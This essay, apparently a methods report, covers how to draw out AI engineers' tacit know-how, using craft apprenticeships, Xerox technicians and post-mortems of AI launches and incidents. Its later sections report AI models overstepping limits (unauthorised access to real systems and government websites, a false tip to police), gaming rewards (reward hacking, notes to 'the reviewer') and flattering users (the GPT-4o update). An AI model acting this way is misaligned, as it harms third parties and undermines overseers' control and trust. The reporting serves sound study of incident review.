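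The interview has turned "a clean checkpoint" into a rule that a newcomer could test, though the rule may still be wrong. If a shallow restart spikes again before reaching the step where the first spike happened, the batch may not be the only cause. The newcomer would then look back through the gradient norm for the point where it stopped settling, and restart from before that point.

### Engineers who interview each other

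An outside interviewer would have struggled with much of that conversation, and a developer may not want to let one in. Having engineers interview their colleagues avoids both problems. *Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight* (Gore, Banks and McDowall, 2018) describes a programme that trained 25 engineering professionals at a petroleum additives company to do this. Three took part in a pilot, and the other 22 had 21 hours of training over three months. They practised task diagrams and knowledge audits on one another, and summarised the results in tables of what was difficult, why, and which cues helped.

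The tables include advice that the company had rarely written down. For example, people starting up a new process in the plant often spend too long in the control room, looking only at the numbers and not at the samples. Several engineers also described noticing a peculiar smell in the morning and adjusting the process in time to save the product. They were surprised that smell mattered so much. An AI engineer who watches the test scores but never reads what the model writes makes much the same mistake as someone who stays in the control room.

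The engineers found interviewing tiring and at first emotionally challenging, even though they knew the subject. Some pairs produced much thinner accounts than others. In one case, the expert thought the information was "robust", but the answers had been monosyllabic and at times condescending. Those involved attributed this to a difference in seniority. A recent hire who has to question the head of pretraining at an AI developer may have the same experience.

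In response, Gore and colleagues wrote a page of tips with the engineers. One is to pair people who don't usually work together, because close colleagues assume too much is obvious. That may be difficult in the small core teams Lambert describes, where everyone who understands the run has worked on it. An engineer from the post-training or evaluation team might be a good compromise. Other tips are to listen first and write afterwards, and to resist swapping anecdotes, which experts who enjoy each other's company will probably find harder.

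Most participants thought the method worked well, though one doubted that it could reach the right level of detail. An experienced researcher separately analysed one of the tasks and produced a table comparable to the engineers'. But Gore and colleagues did not measure whether new engineers learned faster from the results.

### Interviews with people who build models

Nobody seems to have used the critical decision method with people who run pretraining, but a few interview studies are similar in some respects.

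*Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (2024) covers a closely related subject. The researchers held 30-minute interviews with people who work on the data for language models, and asked about their tools, decisions and difficulties. They did not go through any one decision repeatedly. They reported only themes that came up in at least three interviews, which is sensible for describing a profession but would leave out a trick that only one engineer knows.

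In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) used a similar method, applied cognitive task analysis, in hour-long interviews with five senior software engineers, then asked the five to rate the problems that emerged. The chosen problem was a web application with an endless loop that produced no visible error, and the researchers turned it into an exercise for ten junior engineers. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes using the critical decision method itself with programmers who were expert at debugging complex systems. Finding a bug resembles finding out why a training run diverged, but a programmer can often rerun a program in minutes to test an idea, while each test on a large training run may take hours on thousands of chips.

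*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about the future of their work, not past decisions. Its terms are worth copying. The interviewers anonymised all responses and let participants ask for the transcript and adjust their answers within 48 hours. People may still be more willing to give an opinion about the future than to explain why they discarded two days of their employer's computing.

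Feng and colleagues replaced the names of company-specific tools and libraries before showing one engineer's problem to the others. An interviewer could do the same with an account of a rollback, but the details that identify a run, such as its size, optimizer and data, may also be needed to understand the decision.

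## Watching the work and learning to do it

Even a careful interview misses habits that engineers don't know they have. An observer may notice them, and so may a newcomer who gets stuck trying to do the job. Some of the best evidence comes from Nicola Wood, a multimedia designer at Sheffield Hallam University, who spent much of the 2000s recording traditional craftspeople and testing whether others could learn from the results.

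### The bowl turner's grip

In *Transmitting craft knowledge*, Wood (2006) tried to help beginners turn wooden bowls on a pole lathe, which the turner drives with a foot treadle. The expert was her husband, Robin, who had worked out the craft by trial and error from the tools and bowls of its last practitioner. Wood chose not to learn to turn bowls herself because she didn't want the learners to treat her as a teacher. She filmed Robin, made notes and drawings, and watched four people try to use them.

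The first learner, Giles, experimented for about an hour before Robin came in to teach him. Robin told him how to clamp the tool to its rest, but Giles had already settled on a different grip because it held the tool more firmly. Robin was astonished to learn that he used Giles's grip himself most of the time. Watching himself on a laptop only half persuaded him. He was convinced after he stood at the lathe and tried the grips, and said, "Well, there you go, I never knew that!"

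Wood had already spotted the mismatch on film, but Giles showed that it mattered, because the grip Robin recommended worked less well for him. If Wood had only interviewed Robin, she would have recorded a clear, confident description of the wrong grip.

Giles's difficulties also improved Robin's explanations. In earlier interviews, Wood had failed to understand Robin's account of the angle at which the tool should meet the bowl. Robin first told Giles about "tipping up" the tool, which confused him, and then tried describing the angle in degrees. At the end of the day he gave a better explanation, that moving the tool from side to side changes the shape of the bowl and twisting it changes how aggressively it cuts. He was less sure what moving it up and down did.

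Other gaps came from the workshop. Robin is 5 feet 10 inches tall and stands with one foot on a block of wood. Giles and the second learner, Helen, were about six inches shorter, took short stabs at the treadle and wore themselves out. Robin hadn't thought to mention height because the lathe suited him. For the same reason, an engineer may not think to mention their private scripts and saved dashboard views.

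The learning materials also had faults. Helen couldn't match her hands to the photographs of Robin's, because Wood had taken the photographs from an onlooker's position. Wood replaced them with line drawings from the turner's point of view, which Helen could follow. A badly worded label then led her to make the outside of a bowl far from round. The fourth learner, Andy, used a computer version and turned three bowls in an afternoon, though he needed Robin's help with the inside of the first. He had turned wood before, so his success can't be credited to the software alone.

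### Talking during the work or afterwards

Wood asked Robin to narrate while he worked, as the crocheters did for CraftLink, and in another session to comment on a film of himself immediately after working. *Discourse through making* (Wood, 2007) reports that both methods produced useful material, but that Robin often dismissed her questions. The film showed him running his fingertips over the wood. Four times Wood suggested that he was using touch, and each time he denied it or avoided the question, mostly saying he was looking.

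About a year later, Wood needed film of makers using touch for an exhibition and asked him again. This time he readily explained that his fingers could tell torn grain, which he had to remove, from the wood's natural dark marks. The exhibition may have encouraged that answer, and the earlier questions may have sounded like a challenge. An observer should record what the expert's hands did separately from the expert's explanation.

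*Craft knowledge*, a later summary of Wood's research, suggests that craftspeople are defensive because they fear oversimplifying their skill and are uncomfortable not knowing how to explain it. Wood therefore started with general questions for her next expert, a clog maker, and narrowed them over six visits in about two months. She watched each film before the next visit to decide what to ask. He relaxed, and by the last session he was answering direct questions to the camera.

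The clog maker still believed, probably wrongly, that alder would crack unless it dried for weeks before being shaped into soles. Robin worked with fresh alder and avoided cracks by cutting out the centre of the log. The clog maker had switched to sycamore years earlier and had little reason to look into the question again. An engineer who gave up on an optimizer after one bad run could hold a similar belief for years, and every good run with a different optimizer would seem to confirm it.

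For *Capturing and Cultivating Print & Book Craft Practices in the UK*, Butler and Boons (2023) filmed four craftspeople for ten minutes from three angles, including the maker's own viewpoint. To avoid interrupting the work, they waited until the next day to have each maker watch the footage and describe what they had been doing. Butler and Boons had first tried the method on themselves and dropped the cameras in front and behind, which had shown them less.

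Whether engineers should explain their work during it or afterwards probably depends on its pace. An engineer comparing two models' answers can talk while reading, but one dealing with a loss spike at night should be left alone and shown a screen recording the next day. The recording would also show checks that led to no action, which run logs omit. It would show which graphs the engineer opened, in what order, and how long they looked before deciding to do nothing.

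### Learning on purpose

The learner in Wood's next project already knew something about the craft. In *A Tacit Understanding* (Wood, Rust and Horne, 2009), Grace Horne, a contemporary knife maker, trained with two Sheffield craftsmen while Wood filmed. Both craftsmen had started as apprentices in 1957, at age 15.

The first craftsman ground blades on large wet stones and taught Horne in four one-day sessions. When she asked how he knew the blade was at the correct angle, he could only say, "You just feel it." He couldn't offer a hint until she had tried it and he saw from her blade what she was doing wrong. He then mimed a small rocking movement of the hand. Horne later explained to Wood that she would feel for the front edge, then the back edge, and settle on an angle between them.

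The second craftsman made folding knives and was much less forthcoming. He wanted Horne to finish with a perfect knife, so he often took it from her and did the work himself. When he made a mistake on his own knife, he sent her away while he repaired it. She pressed him to explain, and he showed her with his back to the camera. When she asked to film "the little trick", he refused and told her to get back to work.

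Horne then took some parts to the university workshop and taught herself from flow charts that Wood had made from the films. *The new journeyman* (Wood and Horne, 2009) reports that she made two knives and guided two other people through the process. She then made six identical knives to collect examples of faults in the folding mechanism and ways to fix them.

Wood and Horne argue that someone who has just learned a skill explains it better than a master, because the skill has not yet become automatic and they have no old theory to defend. They compare this person to the journeyman of the craft guilds, who had finished an apprenticeship and travelled to work for other masters. The idea is plausible, but Horne was judging her own performance. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent might be an engineer who transferred to the pretraining team six months ago.

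A confident learner can also test the expert. Wood and Horne describe a trainee clog maker who doubted his teacher's feedback and presented one of the teacher's finished soles as his own. The teacher found several faults in it. With an engineer's consent, an elicitor could mix some of the engineer's old decisions, with names removed, into a set for the engineer to criticise.

The knife project produced an online guide with drawings, written steps and short videos. An early trial stalled because the three learners lacked equipment at home and were reluctant to use the website. Wood and colleagues then recruited amateurs from a knife-making forum. Wood and Horne visited the first group, but some later learners made good folding knives using only the guide and advice from the forum. This surprised the researchers, who had assumed that beginners would need some time with an expert.

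The paper doesn't report how many learners took part or how many failed, and Horne was one of the judges. The learners were also keen enough to spend their free time making knives. So the project shows that written guidance can sometimes replace an apprenticeship for motivated people, but not how often.

### Stories about photocopiers

Apprentices also learn from what experienced people tell each other. Julian Orr, a researcher at Xerox, was studying the company's photocopier technicians by 1984 and published his account, *Talking About Machines*, in 1996. According to the summary in Books in Progress, the technicians solved their most baffling problems by discussing them, and the most instructive part of these discussions was the "war stories" they told about earlier repairs.

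Cox (2007), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, explains that when a technician knew many facts about a broken machine that did not fit together, telling stories about similar faults let the group try arranging them differently. Listeners also knew the speaker and how skilled they were, which helped them decide what to believe. Experts left out whatever everyone present already knew, so an outsider could hardly follow, or even recognise that they were telling a story. Some of the stories were about customers, who also needed "fixing".

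Orr's own remedy was to give the technicians radios so that they could keep talking when they were apart. He gave none to managers because they might have used them for surveillance. Xerox became better known for Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote and other experts checked. Each tip gave a problem, its cause and a solution. Cox argues that this format lost much of what Orr had found, including the joint improvisation, the local history of each machine and the dealings with customers. Cox worked from published accounts and had no direct knowledge of events at Xerox.

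The reported savings are hard to verify. Workforce's *Building business values through online knowledge* reports that Eureka had 50,000 tips, was available to 25,000 engineers, and saved nearly 10 per cent on parts and labour, worth $15 million to $20 million a year. If those savings were about a tenth of the total, Xerox was spending only $150 million to $200 million on parts and labour, or $6,000 to $8,000 per engineer, which is far less than a salary. The 10 per cent presumably applied to only some of the repairs, or the figures come from different years.

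*Eureka!* (2000), a notice about an award to Xerox Europe, also reports a 10 per cent saving, and repairs that took 5 per cent less time when technicians used Eureka for diagnosis. But technicians presumably chose when to look something up, so those repairs may have differed from the rest in other ways. Xerox was also selling the system and, as Cox shows, using its research to improve its image. Cox accepts that Eureka worked and saved money. That seems likely, but the amount is uncertain.

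An AI developer could easily build its own Eureka, since guides to failed training runs already use similar headings. It would help an engineer who recognises the symptom. When the symptoms don't fit together, an old chat thread where several people argued about a strange curve may be more useful, even with its wrong guesses. The developer should therefore link each tip to the discussion behind it.

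### Practising without a flagship run

Helen lost a piece of wood and an afternoon to her lopsided bowl. The K2 Team's rollback to step 196,000 discarded about 119 billion tokens of training, or 0.8 per cent of the whole run, and no developer will let a beginner lose that much for practice. The craft studies didn't face this problem, so the alternatives below are inferences.

Managing a small training run alone is the closest a learner can come to turning a bowl. They could cause a loss spike by setting the learning rate too high, then try several rollbacks using the same saved copies and compare the results. But some faults appear only in large runs, so a learner won't see them in small ones, as happened with Marin's trial models.

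Practice on the wrong equipment can do harm. Wood's third learner, Mick, had taught himself on another kind of lathe with a gouge, whose cutting edge lies at 90 degrees to that of Robin's hook tool. He kept holding the hook tool at the angle that suited a gouge and never reliably got a clean cut. An engineer who learns on small models may likewise pick up habits that don't suit a large one.

A learner who shadows an on-call shift sees a real training run, with its pressure and faulty machines, but most shifts are uneventful. If OPT-175B's manual restarts had been spread evenly over its two months of training, about one eight-hour shift in five would have included one. Loss spikes that required judgement would have been rarer.

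The shadow also doesn't make the decisions. When Robin stood beside Giles, Robin tended to correct him before Giles knew that anything was wrong, and Giles found it hard to solve problems for himself. Before the engineer acts, a shadow could write down what they would do in the engineer's place. Each disagreement would then give them both something specific to discuss, without putting the run at risk.

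Simulated incidents let learners practice on rare events at any time. The learner sees the graphs from an old run as they looked at the time and has to choose what to do. But the record covers only what happened after the original engineer's choice. If the engineer restarted from step 196,000 and the learner picks 199,000, nobody knows whether that would have worked unless the developer still has the checkpoint and will pay to run it again.

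A learner in a simulation also knows something is about to go wrong. With SmolLM3, the hard part was suspecting a fault at all while the scores were rising. The exercises should therefore include many ordinary nights when the right decision is to leave the run alone.

### When agents write the code

Engineers at the leading companies now do less of the work that an observer would once have watched. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September. The company had estimated in September that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August. The first figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do.

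Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The skill to observe therefore lies increasingly in setting tasks, checking results and deciding what to accept.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) is the fullest account of this change from inside a developer. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One estimated that their work had shifted by more than 70 per cent towards reviewing and revising code. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. The models have improved a great deal since then. The answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic interviewed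 the first people who responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

Agents leave excellent records of their actions, including every file they edit and every command they run. But if an engineer reads a proposed change for ten minutes and accepts it, the transcript may show only the acceptance, not what they checked, what they skipped or what nearly made them reject it. The human part of the record is also shrinking. Between February and August 2025, the average number of messages a person wrote per Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

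Transcripts also leave out the work that engineers keep for themselves, and with it the unexplained knowledge that an elicitor wants. Interviewees said they kept high-level design and decisions that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. One called the "cold start problem" the biggest obstacle to delegating, because they knew a lot about their team's code that Claude did not. Sometimes doing the job was quicker than explaining it.

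When engineers do delegate such a task, their corrections are worth collecting. If an agent makes a mistake because it lacks context, the engineer may have to write down something they had taken for granted, much as Giles's struggles led Robin to a better explanation. An elicitor could search the transcripts for places where the engineer interrupted or rejected the work, then ask the engineer about them.

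One security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior might suggest. An interviewer would want to know how the engineer recognized the danger. To capture such moments as they happen, an observer could record the engineer's screen during a review and ask them to think aloud. Thinking aloud should disturb reading less than it disturbs turning a bowl. With permission, the observer could also insert a change with a known fault and see how the engineer finds it.

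Anthropic has already collected some difficult moments from real research sessions for another purpose. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step at these moments than a human researcher. It reports that Claude "matched" the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The article doesn't make clear whether matching meant choosing the same step or one at least as good. Either way, the cases where Claude and the researcher chose differently would be good material for interviews.

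Agents are changing apprenticeship too. One Anthropic employee said that 80 to 90 per cent of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer missed having junior colleagues come with questions, though they said the juniors now got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their team worked together. But where people ask Claude instead of colleagues, there are fewer conversations like those of Orr's technicians, in which a beginner could pick up something they hadn't known to ask about.

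Several engineers worried that the skills they need to review Claude's code, which they had learned by writing their own, would fade. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". Some engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to keep in practice. An observer could ask to sit in on one of those sessions, with a junior engineer at the keyboard.

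## Reconstructing release decisions and incidents

People deciding whether to release a model may disagree about what a good model is and how much risk to take, whereas everyone agreed that Robin Wood was trying to make a bowl, even though he didn't know which grip he used. The people involved in a release also each know only part of the evidence. By the time an elicitor interviews them, they know how the release went and may remember the decision as obvious.

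### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, promised better training and more guardrails for a product with 500 million weekly users. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, called it "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's second explanation to a good post-mortem of an outage.

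The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. This update added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

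Before a launch, OpenAI makes four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on prepared questions | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across to experienced staff who talk to it at length | Some testers worried about tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off |
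| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who get the new version | The users seemed to like it |

None of the launch checks specifically measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers were uneasy about it. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and it now says "this was the wrong call."

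The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults.

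OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also committed to blocking launches over problems of behaviour or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. A tester's unease could therefore help block a launch, but OpenAI doesn't explain how much unease is enough or who decides.

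### Questions for the people involved

OpenAI's explanation is unusually candid, but it uses "we" for the testers, the people who overruled them and whoever wrote the explanation. An elicitor would have to tell them apart. The right-hand column lists guesses at who held the relevant knowledge.

| Open question | Who might know |
|---|---|
| What felt off, and in which conversations? | Each expert tester |
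| How many testers had no concerns? | Whoever organised the testing |
| What wording reached the people who decided? | Whoever summarised the tests, and those who read the summary |
| Did anyone argue for a delay, and who could have ordered one? | Everyone at the launch discussion |
| What would a week's delay have cost? | The product managers |
| Why did the launch checks leave out sycophancy? | The researchers on emotional reliance, and the staff who ran the checks |
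| How often had testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out well? | The testers, and whoever kept the earlier test notes |

The answer to the first question may change how we understand the episode. OpenAI writes that testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy because some were more concerned about tone and style. But flattery is partly a matter of tone. A tester who complained that the model gushed would have noticed the problem without calling it sycophancy, and the failure would be that nobody made the connection. If the testers only disliked the length of the answers, their concern was unrelated to the flattery, and listening to them more closely wouldn't help next time. Only the original notes could settle this, because testers asked today have already read about the flattery.

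### What knowing the outcome does

Hindsight bias makes a known outcome seem to have been likely all along, and it also changes which evidence people think mattered. In a 1975 study, Fischhoff gave people a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told different groups different endings. The groups then differed about which details in the passage were relevant. Even when asked to answer as if they didn't know the ending, people couldn't fully set it aside.

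This makes OpenAI's main lesson harder to assess. The company writes that the testers' impressions were "hinting at something important". That may be true, but vague unease before a launch looks important to anyone who knows the launch failed. Evidence is missing on how often testers feel uneasy when nothing is wrong.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers express unease about 90 per cent of faulty updates and 30 per cent of sound ones. Then the chance that an update is faulty, given that the testers are uneasy, is

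(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25 per cent.

If testers are uneasy about 80 per cent of sound updates, the figure falls to about 11 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent assumed at the start. A delay might be justified in both cases, because waiting a few days would do little harm compared with releasing a harmful model to hundreds of millions of people. But without the testers' record on earlier updates, nobody can tell how strong their warning was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, too few to give a reliable rate, though notes on smaller changes might help.

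People also judge the quality of a decision by its result, which psychologists call outcome bias. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated the same medical decision more highly when the patient did well. So an elicitor who studies only failed launches will collect many decisions that sound foolish. A fairer study would also include launches that went ahead despite similar objections and caused no trouble.

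### Three faults that looked like noise

Between August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. The company's post-mortem of 17 September traced this to three separate faults in the systems that serve the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked poorer responses more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that these problems at first looked like normal variation in performance.

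In this incident, staff didn't know what was causing the faults. Everyone presumably wanted them fixed, so nobody had to weigh users' approval against a colleague's unease. The faults overlapped in time and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic explained that its tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers.

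Some users had suspected that Anthropic was lowering quality to save money. In a September blog post, Willison (2025) quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. An interviewer could ask the engineers which explanations they had ruled out themselves, and how.

Anthropic's status page is useful because staff wrote it before they fully understood the incident. In *Model output quality* (2025), an entry from 12 September at 18:30 adds an older model, Opus 3, to those affected by the second fault. Ten minutes later, staff announced in another entry that they had found the root causes and deployed a fix for each. Staff wrote these entries for customers, so the engineers probably expressed more doubt in their own messages.

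The interview about one hard incident suits this kind of problem because the engineer who first stopped treating the complaints as noise can describe what they saw and tried. No single person plays that central role in judging whether a model is good enough to release.

Some incidents involve both kinds of problem. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new set of complaints to three changes. The first was deliberate. On 4 March, staff lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium because long spells of thinking made the program seem frozen. In their tests, the medium setting had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay. When users complained, staff made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed what it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". Staff had known roughly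 how much the change would lower intelligence but misjudged how much users would mind.

The second change contained a bug that made Claude lose track of its earlier reasoning in some sessions. Code reviewers, automated tests and staff who used the program all missed it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. An elicitor studying the bug would interview whoever found it. To understand why the default setting was lowered, the elicitor would need to interview the people who wanted speed and anyone who had wanted to keep the higher setting.

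Nine days before that post-mortem, Fortune (2026) reported an explanation by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. He mentioned the lower default and a February feature that let the model decide how much to reason. That feature is not among the three causes in the post-mortem. Staff may have investigated it and found it harmless. If so, the record should also include how they reached that conclusion.

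### The incident accounts of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its explanation changed over the following month. The Decoder reported that the company at first classed the incidents as infrastructure and operational errors rather than alignment failures, meaning failures in what the model was disposed to do. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. Staff may have learned more in between, or they may have disagreed from the start, with one side's view reaching the public first. An elicitor should keep both dated versions and ask staff why the explanation changed.

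The August post also describes decisions from before the incidents. In February, staff rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the task properly. One sign was that the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Staff returned to a checkpoint from before it had learned the behaviour. Anthropic explains both why staff rolled back the training and how far back they went, which the K2 Team didn't do for step 196,000. Anthropic doesn't say who noticed the notes or whether anyone wanted to carry on without a rollback.

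In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which models practise, for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. A general rule to trust experienced staff more would have done harm here, though it would have helped with GPT-4o, where people sensed a problem but were reassured by the numbers. An interviewer should ask the reviewers about warnings they were right to dismiss as well as those they were wrong to dismiss.

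Haste affected the investigation too. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on AI agents, partly because the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Quick disclosure has benefits, so the first search may have been a reasonable choice even though it missed an incident. It would help to know whether anyone had asked for a slower search.

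In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases involving real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Staff judged the impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. They left out organisations' names and some details, partly because the organisations asked them to. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company didn't say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed. Staff had looked for severe cases first and widened the search when they found none. They also cut live internet access for all internal evaluations until they could confirm that new monitoring worked. This stopped some useful tests along with risky ones, and the people who ran those tests may have objected.

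The reported dates of an incident may not show how the time between them was spent. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder to 18 July. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Those 81 days include the time before anyone noticed, the time staff took to judge how serious it was, and the time they took to decide whom to tell. Different people were probably responsible for each stage, so a reviewer who took a day to understand the case shouldn't be held responsible for the whole delay.

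*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical until months after they happened. A month earlier, OpenAI had begun introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). An elicitor could ask employees how they handled safety concerns before that process existed, and which concerns they kept to themselves.

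### Interviewing a group

People who run large websites have reviewed failures together for years. In an influential 2012 essay, John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy argued for "blameless" post-mortems, in which engineers can describe what they did, saw, expected and assumed without fear of punishment. He reasoned that engineers who expect blame leave out the details that would prevent the next failure. Google's published template for post-mortems also asks where the team got lucky. This is worth asking about releases too, because a lucky launch causes no incident and nobody reviews it.

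The elicitor should interview people separately before they discuss the events as a group. In a 2003 experiment by Fiona Gabbert and colleagues, pairs of people watched films of the same event without knowing that the films differed. After discussing it, 71 per cent reported something they could only have learned from their partner. Group discussion can also leave out what only one person knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups often failed to choose the best candidate when each member knew different facts in that candidate's favour, because they tended to discuss the facts everyone shared.

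A procedure for a release decision could go like this:

1. Save the test notes, chat messages, drafts and dashboards as they stood before the launch, and mark anything that people edited later.
2. List everyone who supplied evidence, made the decision or objected, including people who were not at the meeting.
3. Interview each of them alone, starting with the most junior, and ask them not to compare answers. Fix a moment before asking about it. "What had you read by Wednesday evening?" is better than "Did you see the warnings?"
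4. Ask each person what they expected to happen, how sure they were and what would have changed their mind.
5. Build one timeline with a separate column for each person, showing when each piece of information reached them.
6. Bring the group together to correct the timeline. Someone who had no part in the decision should run the meeting, and nobody should have to agree on a cause.
7. Where accounts still conflict, write down both, with the evidence for each and the role of the person who gave it.

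The separate columns are there for cases like this invented one. On Monday, a tester writes that the model agrees with everything she says. On Tuesday, a coordinator summarises 12 testers' notes as "minor concerns about tone". On Wednesday, the head of the launch reads the summary alongside an excellent A/B result and approves the release. A month later, the tester says she warned them, and the head of the launch says nobody warned him. Both are telling the truth. The coordinator's summary, which nobody remembers, is the most useful item in the record because it shows how the warning was lost.

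The procedure combines methods from other fields, and I know of no trial of it at an AI developer. Gabbert's participants discussed a short film, whereas colleagues may have talked about a failed launch for weeks before anyone interviews them. By then, separate interviews can't keep their accounts independent, and the oldest written notes deserve the most weight. People may also have legal reasons to word their answers carefully. Recording roles instead of names gives them some protection, but in a small team a role such as head of pretraining still identifies the person.

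### One maker, many deciders

The craft methods treat the maker as one person with undisputed aims. In Batra and colleagues' grammar, a revision loop begins when a knitter sees that the work doesn't match what they had in mind. Members of a release team may disagree, and the label doesn't specify whose view it reflects. Launching the GPT-4o update was the normal next step to the people who trusted the A/B test, but a departure from good practice to an uneasy tester, so labeling the launch a "branch" adopts the tester's view. The grammar would need a way to record who objected, who had the authority to decide and what happened to the objection.

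Interviews about hard decisions have a similar limit. Klein and MacGregor ask interviewees what they were trying to achieve, which worked for a fire commander who wanted to get a woman off an overpass. Dias and colleagues came closer to studying a group by interviewing surgeons, anaesthetists and perfusionists about one filmed operation, but all of them wanted the patient to survive. Orr's technicians argued about what was wrong with a photocopier, but they could settle the argument by fixing it.

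A release dispute may have no test that can settle it. Two people could agree that an update will flatter one user in fifty too much and still disagree about launching it, because only one of them finds that rate tolerable. An interviewer who asks only "Was it ready?" will get a prediction and a preference mixed together. It is better to ask "How often will it do this?" and then "How often would be too often?" If the answers to the first question differ, someone has relevant experience that the others lack, or someone is mistaken, and later data can help show which. If only the answers to the second differ, the disagreement is about values, and recording the winner's answer as expertise would misrepresent it.

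## Writing up the record and testing it on other people

An engineer on call at night will not read the transcript of a two-hour interview, so somebody has to turn the interviews and logs into a shorter record. They then need to test it on people who weren't involved, because the writer and the expert already know what it is supposed to mean.

### Choosing a form

| Form | What it contains | Who it suits | Main weakness |
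|---|---|---|---|
| Table of cues | What to look at, and what normal and abnormal look like | An engineer on call | Says little about what to do when cues conflict |
| Decision guide | Steps or questions in order, with conditions | A new engineer, or an evaluator checking whether staff follow their own rules | Fails in cases the writer didn't foresee |
| Annotated case | One real decision, with dates, options, reasons and failed attempts | A regulator or researcher | Takes too long to read in an emergency |
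| Training scenario | An incident in which the learner has to decide what to do | A new engineer who is not yet on call | Costs a lot to build |

Doctors at Cincinnati Children's Hospital used a table of cues and a set of scenarios to teach trainees to recognise sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Its early signs are subtle. Militello taught a team there the critical decision method, and the team interviewed six experienced doctors, four senior trainees and four interns. The 14 interviews produced 23 incidents. At least two analysts listed the cues in each incident and then settled their differences. One cue, how fast colour returns to the skin after someone presses it, got its own table because doctors judged it in different ways. A record of AI engineers' know-how might need a similar table for "a clean checkpoint".

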